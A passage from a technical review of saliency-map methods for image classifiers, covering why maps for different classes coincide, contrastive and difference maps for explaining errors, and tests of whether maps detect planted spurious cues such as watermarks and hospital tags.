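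The good results on DenseNet depend on the layer. The researchers first used the last convolution. When they switched to the final normalisation layer, just before pooling, every method except Score-CAM and CASE failed. They attribute the difference to how selective the features are. Fewer than 20 feature maps were active for a typical class in the last convolution, compared with about a thousand in the normalisation layer.

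DenseNet's design suggests a less flattering explanation. Each convolutional layer in a block adds 32 feature maps to those it inherits, and the classifier in DenseNet-201 uses 1,920. The last convolution produces only the final 32, so fewer than 20 active maps is not especially sparse, and a saliency map made there leaves out nearly all the feature maps the classifier uses. The normalisation layer contains all 1,920 and seems the fairer choice. When that layer is used, Grad-CAM fails on all four networks. Williamson and colleagues also retrained DenseNet on smaller images with five random seeds, and all the methods passed each time. Luck in training is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the retraining does not settle which layer to use.

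It is less clear how far these failures extend to errors, because the researchers discarded every misclassified image. When a classifier is right and confident, the runner-up may be a class to which it gave a very low probability. Explaining an error requires comparing the predicted class with the true one. In the misclassified bark photographs that Ali and colleagues show, Grad-CAM marked the same patch for both species, which agrees with the diagnostic, but there are only a few of these photographs.

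High overlap can also be correct. Williamson and colleagues' illustrated pairs include a green lizard with an American chameleon and a valley with a cliff. If a photograph shows one lizard, the evidence for both species is on that lizard, and a faithful method should mark it in both maps. The researchers write that maps for unrelated labels, such as "airplane" and "barbell", should differ more than maps for "terrier" and "poodle", but they pool all pairs in their test and don't check this.

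The threshold is arbitrary too, and the p-values do not show how large the overlaps were. With hundreds of images, a method whose typical overlap was a little under 50% could pass easily. Grad-CAM is also coarse. ResNet-50's last feature maps usually have 7 × 7 positions, and 5% of 49 is about two and a half, so the test mostly checks whether the two maps peak in the same spot.

### Why the maps coincide

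Two classes' maps can match just because the classes share features. If one feature dominates the image, each class's activation map is roughly that feature map multiplied by the class's weight. Any two classes with positive weights then have maps of roughly the same shape, and rescaling removes the difference in magnitude. The theorem on strong activations supports this, since a place where the network responds strongly is likely to matter under many different sets of weights.

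Dropping negative values can hide the remaining difference. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a tame wolf "dog", and its network has one feature map for muzzles and one for collars. "Dog" has a weight of 1 for muzzles and 0 for collars, while "wolf" has 0.9 for muzzles and −1 for collars. There are no biases.

| Place | Muzzle | Collar | Map for "dog" | Map for "wolf" | Either map as displayed |
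|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | 1 |
| Upper right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| Lower left | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 3 | 8 | 4.2 | |

The totals differ by 3.8, and the collar accounts for 3 of that. After the software sets negative values to zero and divides each map by its maximum, the two displays are identical and highlight only the muzzle. Someone who sees both would conclude that the network relied on the same region for both classes, but the unprocessed values show that it mislabelled the wolf mainly because of the collar.

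Edges are another source of agreement, at least in maps made from gradients. Adebayo and colleagues analyze a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. In a uniform area this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even when the filter is random. They suggest that something similar may happen in deep networks, but do not prove it.

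### Methods that lose the class on the way back

For one family of methods, there is a mathematical reason why maps for different classes mark the same regions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the target class's logit and passes it back through the network, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs. One common version counts only positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 6, 2 and −3 to a neuron, they receive 75%, 25% and 0% of the neuron's relevance.

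Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write each layer's shares as a matrix $Z$ with no negative entries. The map for class $c$ is then a product of these matrices and a vector $v_c$, which holds the class's logit and zeros for all other classes:

$$M_c = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v_c$$

Under fairly mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices provably approaches a rank-one matrix, $a\,b^\top$. The map then becomes $a\,(b^\top v_c)$, where $a$ is a picture that does not depend on the class and $b^\top v_c$ is a single number. Choosing another class therefore changes only the picture's brightness, and rescaling removes that difference.

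For example, suppose every layer has two neurons. The first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. All the relevance for class A starts in the first neuron, and all the relevance for class B starts in the second.

| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
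|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

Each layer blends the two starting points, and without negative numbers no later layer can separate them again. By the fifth layer, the maps for A and B are practically the same.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect on 200 ImageNet images, comparing the map for the true class with the map for a randomly chosen one. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge in this way and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On one image, VGG-16's LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" had a summed absolute difference of only 0.000371 after rescaling. A near-perfect match with a random class is stronger evidence of class insensitivity than the overlap between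 the top two classes. A random class usually has little to do with the picture, so shared evidence is a poor explanation for the match.

The affected methods include the LRP version above, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image, was the only modified method unaffected. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when the researchers removed that feature, it converged too. Plain and integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and SHAP do not have this problem, though Grad-CAM still marked the same places for two classes in the overlap test.

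The proof does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because setting negative gradients to zero is not a matrix multiplication. Its maps still stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer. They also confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random, so the original study overstated how insensitive the maps were to randomisation.

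Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, argue that Guided Backpropagation maps contain class information. They used photographs showing several kinds of object and made a map for each kind. The maps for any two classes were non-zero at almost exactly the same pixels, but their average values differed by 0 to 80% of the larger average. The usual rescaling hides these differences.

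A difference in average brightness is weak evidence by itself, because a method that kept only one number about the class would also produce it. Gu and Tresp found stronger evidence by dividing each map by its total, separately for red, green and blue, and subtracting one class's map from the other's. If the maps had differed only in brightness, the subtraction would have left nothing, but the remainder was useful.

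They tested it on artificial errors, made with adversarial attacks that change a photograph too slightly for people to see but alter the classifier's prediction. With the existing methods, the map for the predicted class looked the same before and after the attack, although the prediction had changed. The subtracted maps did change. For a photograph of a vulture, the map marked the head when the attack failed and the wings when VGG-16 predicted "kite". Altering the pixels that the subtracted maps ranked highest also restored the correct prediction more often than altering those chosen by other methods.

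So a Guided Backpropagation map seems to contain some information about the class that an ordinary heatmap does not show. It is uncertain whether the same holds for natural mistakes, since an attack can spread its changes over the whole picture, while a confusing object does not.

### Pictures in which the evidence lies apart

Maps for two classes are most likely to differ when the image shows something from each class. In an example from *What Pixels Are Enough?*, a small vision transformer gave a picture of an ice-cream sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The mask for "ice cream" lay on the white scoop, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" lay on the brown drizzle. Each mask had a budget of about 1.5% of the image.

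This is only one favourable picture, and the method searches for one sufficient set of pixels when an image may contain several. In a basket of strawberries, it tends to keep one or a few of them. Even when the researchers repeated the search for the same class and model with different random seeds, the masks overlapped on only about 62% of their combined area. A moderate difference between two classes' masks could therefore be due to chance. The scoop and drizzle masks are probably too distinct for that, since each fell on the thing its class names.

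There is less evidence for transformers in general, and it more often concerns whether maps change with the model's weights than whether they change with the class. The same paper compared masks from a trained model with masks from a fully randomised one on 100 images. The two sets shared about 4% of their combined area, so the masks depend on what the model has learned, but the comparison doesn't measure how often masks for two similar classes would differ.

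FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds, gives researchers more control over where the evidence is. Its 50 classes are built from exchangeable parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Its contrastivity score measures how well a method distinguishes between classes. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for a ResNet-50 on 500 images. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the results, scored 0.63, Grad-CAM 0.68, Ablation-CAM 0.83 and Score-CAM 0.85. The paper's own method, which builds its maps from named concepts, scored 0.92.

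Grad-CAM again does poorly. But Ablation-CAM, which failed the overlap test on an ordinary ResNet-50, does quite well on the artificial birds. The two scores measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable. A plausible reason for the difference is that the artificial birds differ in parts that are in separate places, whereas the top two classes for a photograph often depend on the same animal. If so, a method's class sensitivity on one set of images doesn't reliably predict how it will behave on a particular mistake.

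## Maps that contrast the wrong class with the right one

Saliency maps for two classes can look nearly the same and still differ in the one region that decided the label. Subtracting one map from the other removes what they share and leaves that region. When a classifier makes an error, people usually want to know why it chose the wrong class rather than the right one, and the difference map suits that question.

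### Subtracting one map from another

Subtraction makes sense for any saliency method that is linear in the logit. For such a method, the map of a difference between two logits equals the difference between the two maps:

$$M[z_a - z_b] = M[z_a] - M[z_b]$$

The plain gradient has this property as long as nobody takes absolute values, because the slope of a difference is the difference of the slopes. Integrated gradients has it when both maps use the same baseline, and so does occlusion when it records changes in logits. Grad-CAM has it until its last step, which sets negative values to zero. For class activation maps, the difference is

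$$M_a(u,v) - M_b(u,v) = \sum_k (w_{ka} - w_{kb})\,A_k(u,v)$$

Subtracting one class's map from the other's removes any feature that both classes weight equally, however strongly it responds. Ignoring the biases, the remaining values add up to the number of positions in the map times the gap between the logits. *Divisive Decisions* (2025), which uses saliency maps to train two-class classifiers, subtracts the maps because the difference decides the label.

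Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a husky in the snow as a wolf. It has feature maps for fur, ears and snow. The husky score weights these maps 1, 1 and 0, the wolf score weights them 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and neither score has a bias term.

| Region | Fur | Ears | Snow | Map for "husky" | Map for "wolf" | "Wolf" minus "husky" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Back | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
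| Tail | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 12 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 15 | 1 |

The logits are 3.5 for "husky" and 3.75 for "wolf". The two maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, where 1 would mean that they differ only in overall brightness. Both are brightest on the head, and the background is the weakest region in the wolf map. Yet the difference map shows that the background caused the error. The background favors "wolf" by 2 and the head favors "husky" by 1, which leaves a net difference of 1. Dividing that by the number of regions, four, gives the wolf logit's lead of 0.25. When the snow in the background is removed, the wolf logit falls to 3.25 and the classifier correctly answers "husky".

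Someone with only the wolf map might test it by covering the head. That would subtract 6 from the husky logit and 5 from the wolf logit, leaving 2 and 2.5 and doubling the lead of "wolf".

We have to subtract the maps before any rescaling. If we first divide each map by its maximum, the difference becomes 0 for the ears, 0.13 for the back and tail, and 0.4 for the background. The background still stands out, but the ears no longer count against "wolf", and the back and tail seem to favour it. Rescaling after subtraction can mislead too. *Divisive Decisions* subtracts the false class's raw map from the true class's and then stretches the result to run from 0 to 1. Here that would give 1 for the ears, 0.67 for the back and tail, and 0 for the background, so the back and tail would look fairly important and the background would be black. This may not matter for training, but a person needs a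 colour scale on which zero is neutral.

*Finer-CAM* (2025) lets users choose how strongly to subtract the second class. In one example it compares two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, and finds the difference in their wings. It needs only the classifier weights for the grandala, not a photograph of one. The adjustable strength is less helpful for explaining an error. If we subtract half of the husky map from the wolf map, all four regions get the value 2, so no region stands out. Only full subtraction gives values that add up to the lead.

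Even then, as with the two "fox" models, the map marks the background without identifying which feature of it the model responded to. A model that responded to any pale surface would give the same map as one that responded to snow.

### Which class to subtract

For a known error, the obvious class to subtract is the true one. Most contrastive methods are designed for the more general case of explaining a prediction when nobody has named an alternative, so they need a rule for choosing one. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), which applies Grad-CAM to a difference of logits, describes three options: subtracting the average of all other logits, the highest of them, or a smooth combination in which higher logits count more.

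*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) argues for a combination of this last kind. It first shows why a map for a single class can mislead even in a linear model. If we increase every class's weight on one feature by the same amount, every class's map changes but no prediction does. In the husky example, adding 1 to both snow weights would raise the background to 4 in the husky map and 6 in the wolf map, but the difference would still be 2.

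Their weighted contrast subtracts the maps of all other classes in proportion to how likely the network considers them:

$$M_t^{\text{weighted}} = M_t - \sum_{s \ne t} \alpha_s M_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k \ne t} e^{z_k}}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ are the probabilities the other classes would have if the target class $t$ did not exist. With 1,000 classes this looks like 1,000 maps, but one is enough. A small increase in the target's logit raises its probability at the rate $p_t(1-p_t)$, and a small increase in another class's logit lowers it at the rate $p_t\,p_s$. Since $p_s/(1-p_t)$ is exactly $\alpha_s$, the gradient of the probability is

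$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{s \ne t} \alpha_s \nabla z_s\Big)$$

The bracket is the weighted contrast of the gradients, so taking the gradient after the softmax instead of before it produces a contrastive map, up to a constant factor. Wang and Wang extend this to several other methods, including Grad-CAM without its last step. The smooth version of DiffGradCAM should give the same map, because the gradient of $z_t - \ln\sum_{s \ne t} e^{z_s}$ is also the expression in the bracket.

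The other two rules have weaknesses. Wang and Wang found that subtracting the average barely changes the Grad-CAM map in a network that classifies 200 bird species. Subtracting only the strongest rival makes the maps for the top two classes exact negatives of each other and leaves out the third class.

When the classifier makes an error, though, the weighted contrast can emphasize a class other than the true one. Suppose the network gives the predicted class 50%, the true class 10% and a third class 40%. The third class then gets a weight of 0.8 and the true class only 0.2, so the map mostly shows why the network did not choose the third class. Using the direct difference between the predicted and true classes avoids this. The two methods agree when the true class has nearly all the remaining probability, which is more likely if it ranks second, as it did in roughly three quarters of the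 bark classifier's errors.

Photographs with several objects raise a similar problem. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, describe a photograph of a cello and a guitar for which the top five classes were "cello", "acoustic guitar", "banjo", "violin" and "electric guitar". Contrasting "cello" with all the others mixes the question of which object the label refers to with that of what the object is. They therefore group labels that a network often ranks highly for the same image, contrast the groups, and then contrast the labels within each group. For "cello" against "violin", the map highlighted the bottom of the instrument's body.

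Another of their photographs shows a screwdriver that GoogLeNet really did mislabel as "syringe", with a probability of 0.50 against 0.38 for "screwdriver". The Grad-CAM maps for the two classes were almost identical, while the contrastive maps marked the shaft for "syringe" and the handle for "screwdriver". Xie and colleagues also asked 60 postgraduate students to match pairs of maps with pairs of labels. Each student saw maps from one of three methods. Those who saw ordinary maps matched 45% correctly, about what guessing would give, and those who saw the two-stage maps matched 83%. Contrast evidently makes the maps easier to tell apart, but a person can match a map to a label without knowing why the network made a mistake.

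### Testing the weighted contrast

Wang and Wang tested whether their maps find the features that separate two classes. They took images for which the second most likely class had a probability above 10%, kept the regions with positive values in that class's map, and blurred the rest. If the map is right, the probability of this class should rise relative to that of the top class. They measured this with the relative probability, which rescales the probabilities of the top two classes to add up to one.

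Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated this with a VGG-16 network trained on photographs of 200 bird species. They blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so that neither had an advantage. The table gives their average results for Grad-CAM.

| Class explained | Relative probability before blurring | Positive regions kept, ordinary map | Positive regions kept, contrastive map | Negative regions kept, ordinary map | Negative regions kept, contrastive map |
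|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Runner-up | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping only the positive regions of the contrastive map raised the runner-up's share from 0.288 to 0.759, enough on average to overturn the decision, while keeping those of the ordinary map raised it only to 0.461. Keeping only the regions marked as negative for the runner-up in the ordinary map also raised its share, to 0.402, so the sign of an ordinary map is a poor guide to which of two classes a region favours. The original paper had reported very similar figures for the positive regions, 0.406 with the ordinary map and 0.776 with the contrastive one.

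These results are strong but not very surprising. Eriksson and colleagues point out that a method following the gradient of the probability should do better when the test measures probability. They also note that others had already taken gradients after the softmax, and they consider the paper's main contribution to be its explanation of why this gives a contrast.

Another experiment slightly increased or decreased each pixel according to the sign of its map value. The reproduction confirmed that changes based on the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy, while changes based on the ordinary gradient mainly raised the logit. To reproduce this result, Eriksson and colleagues had to correct an equation and limit the change to each pixel to 0.003 instead of the published 0.001.

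They could not reproduce the look of the heatmaps. The negative areas in their versions were much larger than in the original figures, probably because the original paper did not explain how the heatmaps were drawn. This matters more for a reader than for the blurring test, since a larger coloured area makes more of the picture seem to have counted against a class. They also found that the bird in the original paper's opening figure was mislabelled. The figure appears to show the network misclassifying a black-footed albatross as a "northern fulmar" with a probability of 0.731, but the network may have been right.

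The contrast also nearly disappears when the network is confident. On images where the runner-up had less than 10%, keeping the positive regions left the top class at 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one, and the two maps looked alike. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the many unlikely classes cancel each other out in the weighted sum. The same would happen with a confident error. In such cases, they recommend comparing the predicted class with the correct one. That map may still resemble the ordinary one, because classes with higher logits tend to have stronger gradients. The resemblance isn't necessarily a fault, since if a photograph contains hardly any evidence for the true class, most of the difference between the two classes is evidence for the wrong one.

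Contrastive Grad-CAM worked less well on transformers. A vision transformer lets every patch of the image influence every other from the first layer, so a value at one position in a late layer need not describe that part of the image. Eriksson and colleagues trained one on photographs of 101 kinds of food, and most of its contrastive Grad-CAM maps seemed unrelated to the image. The few good ones came from layers they had picked for that particular photograph. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which multiplies the attention values of successive layers to trace information back to the original patches, worked better. On a plate of pad thai and rice, it marked the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and the contrastive version was more detailed. They judged the transformer maps only by eye, so these examples are much weaker evidence than the blurring results.

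### Other ways of making the contrast

Prabhushankar and colleagues make maps for "Why P, rather than Q?" by using the gradient of a loss in Grad-CAM instead of the gradient of a logit. They compute the training loss for the network's answer P with Q as the correct label. The gradient of that loss describes how the network would have to change to answer Q.

With the usual loss for classifiers, $-\ln p_Q$, this is closely related to subtraction. The gradient of the loss is the weighted contrast for Q multiplied by $-(1-p_Q)$. When P has nearly all the probability, the gradient is approximately $\nabla z_P - \nabla z_Q$, the unweighted difference between the two classes' gradients. The formula also explains the map produced when Q is the same as P. The network labelled a photograph of a dog and a cat "bull-mastiff", and the map for "Why bull-mastiff, rather than bull-mastiff?" marked the cat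 because the cat was keeping the network from complete confidence.

Most of the 999 possible contrasts for this photograph give the same explanation, but Prabhushankar and colleagues got more specific maps from collections of similar classes, such as cars or traffic signs. The map for a car's body style marked the roof when the alternatives were a convertible and a coupé, and the map for a "no right turn" sign marked the place where the bottom of the arrow was missing. These examples are appealing, but Prabhushankar and colleagues did not check them by altering the marked regions.

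CASE, the method that passed the overlap test on every network, removes shared evidence by projection. For each target class, Williamson and colleagues find the three classes that the model most often confuses with it on a separate set of images. They compute the gradient $g$ of the target's logit with respect to the feature maps, and the average gradient $h$ for the three confused classes. Then they subtract the part of $g$ that points in the same direction as $h$:

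$$g_{\text{CASE}} = g - \frac{g \cdot h}{h \cdot h}\,h$$

The rest of the procedure follows Grad-CAM, including the step that drops negative values. The projection could in principle remove nearly everything and leave an empty map, but this did not happen in any of the 4,774 maps checked.

The husky photograph shows that a projection is not the same as a difference between classes. Suppose "husky" is the only class confused with "wolf". The weights for "wolf" are (1, 0.5, 0.5) and those for "husky" are (1, 1, 0), so the projection subtracts 0.75 times the husky weights and leaves (0.25, −0.25, 0.5). Up to a constant, the resulting map is 0.5 on the head, 1 on the back, 1 on the tail and 2 on the background. The background is now the brightest region, a clear improvement on the ordinary wolf map. But the back and tail are half as bright as the background, although fur counts equally for both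 classes, and the values no longer add up to the lead. The confused classes are also the same for every image with a given target, so the true class of a particular error may not be among them.

To test faithfulness, Williamson and colleagues hid the top 5% of pixels in each map and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On ConvNeXt, the average fall was 0.205 for CASE and 0.192 for Grad-CAM, not a significant difference, but CASE did significantly better than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. No method differed significantly from CASE on ResNet or DenseNet. On VGG, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE (0.132). The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as beating CASE on VGG, but the average it gives for Grad-CAM++ is only 0.102.

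Williamson and colleagues suggest that features unique to a class may affect confidence less than features it shares with others. This is plausible, because hiding fur would leave the gap between "wolf" and "husky" unchanged but would raise the scores of classes without fur relative to both. A fall in confidence therefore doesn't show whether a map found the difference between two particular classes. It would be more useful to measure the change in the gap between the two classes' logits, and to include misclassified images, which this test left out.

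A method in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) starts from misclassified images. It generates a counterfactual, a changed version of the image that the network classifies correctly, and takes the difference between the weighted feature maps before and after the change. The method treats regions that lose strength as support for the wrong class and regions that gain strength as support for the right one. The explanation presumably depends on which counterfactual the method finds, since an error can often be corrected in more than one way.

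### Sorting maps by the question

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that much of the confusion about saliency maps comes from not stating which question a map is for. Their taxonomy sorts questions by whether they concern a single class or a contrast, and by whether they concern specific classes or broader groups. "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" concern specific classes, while "Why dog?" and "Why car and not truck?" concern groups. Some questions mix the two levels, such as "Why sports car and not other cars?"

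The right question to ask about an error depends on how far the network went wrong. If it labels a husky "wolf", the natural contrast is between those two classes. If it labels a husky "minibus", someone may first want to know why it did not recognise any kind of dog. To make a map for such a question, Elisha and colleagues add up the scores of all the classes in a group before applying the saliency method.

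They also propose a measure for each of four kinds of question. To compare two classes, they take the network's top class A and its strongest rival B from the same group, map the regions that favour B over A, and black them out step by step. The score is A's average lead over B across these steps. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, contrastive Grad-CAM scored 22.64 and contrastive integrated gradients 13.48. On the larger of two transformers, contrastive attention rollout scored 14.66 and contrastive Grad-CAM 12.49, which fits the impression from the food photographs.

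The scores are harder to interpret than the taxonomy. The classifier already ranks A higher at the start, so even a map that marks irrelevant pixels can get a positive score. The comparison also includes only contrastive versions of the methods, so it doesn't show how much the contrast helped. Elisha and colleagues conclude from higher scores on group questions that groups are easier to explain than single classes. That may be true, but the four measures use different formulas, so a higher score on one doesn't establish it.

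### What contrast adds to the explanation of an error

A signed difference map between the predicted and true classes shows, at least at the level of regions, why the network chose one class rather than the other. This meets the first of the three requirements, but only for someone who already knows the true label.

Whether the difference map is faithful depends on the method used to make the two original maps. For class activation maps in a network that ends in averaging and a linear layer, the difference accounts for the whole gap between the two logits, apart from the biases. In other networks, the difference map keeps the faults of the original maps. If a method loses most of the class information as it works back through the network, subtracting its maps cannot restore that information.

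The map still largely fails the requirement to identify features, because it shows whether a region favoured the right or the wrong class on balance, but not which features did so. A difference of zero is also ambiguous. It can mean that a feature counts equally for both classes, as fur does on the husky's back, or that two strong features in the region cancelled out.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) tries to fill this gap by dividing the lead among features instead of regions. In the husky example, this would give 0 for fur, −0.25 for ears and +0.5 for snow, which add up to the lead of 0.25. In a real network nobody knows the features in advance, so Visser et al. use an algorithm to find ten recurring patterns, or concepts, in the network's responses to images of one class. They then apply integrated gradients to the difference between two logits, with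 the strengths of the ten concepts as inputs.

Their ResNet-50 often confused "beagle" and "English foxhound". One concept that mattered a good deal for "beagle" in general had little effect on the choice between the two, and another strongly favoured "foxhound". Several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects on the gap between the logits partly cancelled out. The network confused beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and more of the concepts favoured "beagle" in that comparison. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the method's two top-ranked concepts changed the gap more than removing random ones.

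These scores come closer than any heatmap to a list of features that counted for and against each class. They are approximate, because ten concepts cannot fully reproduce the network's responses, and Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes. The method identifies each concept only by a number and a set of image crops, so a person has to work out what the crops have in common.

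## Do maps find the cause when the cause is known?

When a classifier mislabels an ordinary photograph, nobody knows the cause, so nobody can check whether a saliency map shows it. Researchers therefore study networks in which they have planted a cause, or they remove a suspected cause and see whether the error goes away.

Saliency maps owe much of their reputation to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, in which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used them to help trace a classifier's "horse" decisions to a photographer's tag on the pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Clever Hans was a real horse that responded to subtle facial expressions of the people questioning him, though he appeared to understand human language. He could not answer without seeing a face. Hiding the face was a good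 test because it removed the suspected cause and left the question unchanged.

A tag is easy to identify with a saliency map because it covers a small area, and a viewer who sees it highlighted knows at once what it is and that it has nothing to do with horses. The discovery shows that maps can expose a spurious cue, but not how often they miss one, since a missed cue may never be found.

### Why hiding pixels is not enough

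Some tests in earlier sections hid or blurred a map's highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the score fell. As with occlusion maps, the score may fall only because the training data contained no images altered this way.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues add a second objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). Suppose a network outputs "cancer" if an X-ray shows either a tumour or a cancer centre's timestamp, and one X-ray has both. The output stays the same whichever feature we hide first, so the test scores that feature as useless.

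Retraining the network on the altered images ensures that they resemble its training data. But if a second feature allows the same accuracy as the hidden one, the retrained network can switch to it, making it look as if the original network never used the hidden feature. Comparing the map with what a doctor would look at does not help either, because the network may have reached the doctor's answer using other features.

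### Artefacts planted in bird photographs

Zhou, Booth and colleagues made datasets in which a network had to use a feature they had added. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and replaced the labels with coin flips, so the birds' appearance no longer predicted the labels. Then they altered every image with a positive label in one of five ways: a watermark, a blur, a change of brightness, a shift of hue or added pixel noise. A network that ignored the alteration would get only half the labels right on average, so one with 95% accuracy must have relied on it.

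The researchers trained 100 such networks, and 70 passed 95%. For these they measured what share of each map's total value fell within the region $R$ that the alteration could affect:

$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. The share should be close to 1. A random map would give $R$ a share about equal to the fraction of the image that $R$ covers.

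None of the five methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently achieved a share close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Its performance varied a lot with the type of alteration. It was best on watermarks, the only type for which its share rose steadily as a network's accuracy improved during training. It also did better with large watermarks than with small ones, although people need most help with the cues they would otherwise overlook.

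The measure is strict because faint noise spread over the whole bird lowers the share even if the brightest spot is in the right place. A person looking at the heatmap would probably start with that spot, but without knowing the true cause, they can't tell the noise from a second cause.

The maps were better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. Zhou, Booth and colleagues suggest that the networks detected the watermark and gave the negative label by default when it was missing. Suppose a network has learned to associate a cancer centre's timestamp with cancer, and a cancer patient's X-ray comes from a general hospital that adds no timestamp. The network wrongly labels the X-ray "healthy" because the timestamp is missing from the corner. Covering that empty corner barely changes the network's output, so occlusion or LIME will tend to leave it unmarked and highlight something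 else.

### Faults in the data and the model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault and got a more favourable result for one of them, a spurious background. They pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network was still 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal. They compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. For 13 of the methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70, far above what random noise would score. They concluded that the maps can diagnose this fault.

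Zhou, Booth and colleagues dispute what the ideal map should look like. They trained a network on the same data, and it was highly accurate when shown the background alone, the animal alone, or both. A faithful map of such a network might well mark the animal too, so a score of 0.6 could come from a bad map or from a good map of a network that used both. They avoided this ambiguity by replacing the labels with coin flips.

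The maps did worse when the fault was in the labels. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and compared each one's map with the map from a network trained with the right label. The two maps were similar for all methods, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99, which is unsurprising because the image shows the same bird in the same place in both cases. A map of a misclassified image is therefore unlikely to reveal that the error came from bad training labels.

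In another test, a network trained to recognise handwritten digits had to classify pictures of clothes, so all its answers were wrong. Its plain-gradient maps still looked much like those of a network trained on clothes, with an SSIM of 0.70. The blank area around each garment may account for some of the similarity. However, the two networks' rankings of the pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

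Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predicted labels and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. For a sound classifier, the median rating was 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For one that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, in the same order. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but they did not clearly reject this classifier. They rejected one trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The researchers concede that this may depend on the task, since people who could not recognise dog breeds would not have noticed the wrong predictions.

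### Cues that nobody suspects

The researchers in those tests knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the user does not. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class only. For the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age, they put the tag on images of children before puberty.

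The researchers added the cue to images that a network had not assigned to the cue's class. They counted the network as reliant on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to that class, and as sound if fewer than 10% did. When a reliant network labels a tagged X-ray of an adult's hand "pre-puberty", the error therefore has a known cause.

The table gives the average SSIM for the tag. The first two rows for each dataset compare maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The third row compares the maps that the two networks produce for untagged images.

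| Data and comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands: reliant network, against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands: sound network, against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands: reliant against sound, no tag in the image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Dogs: reliant network, against the tag alone | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
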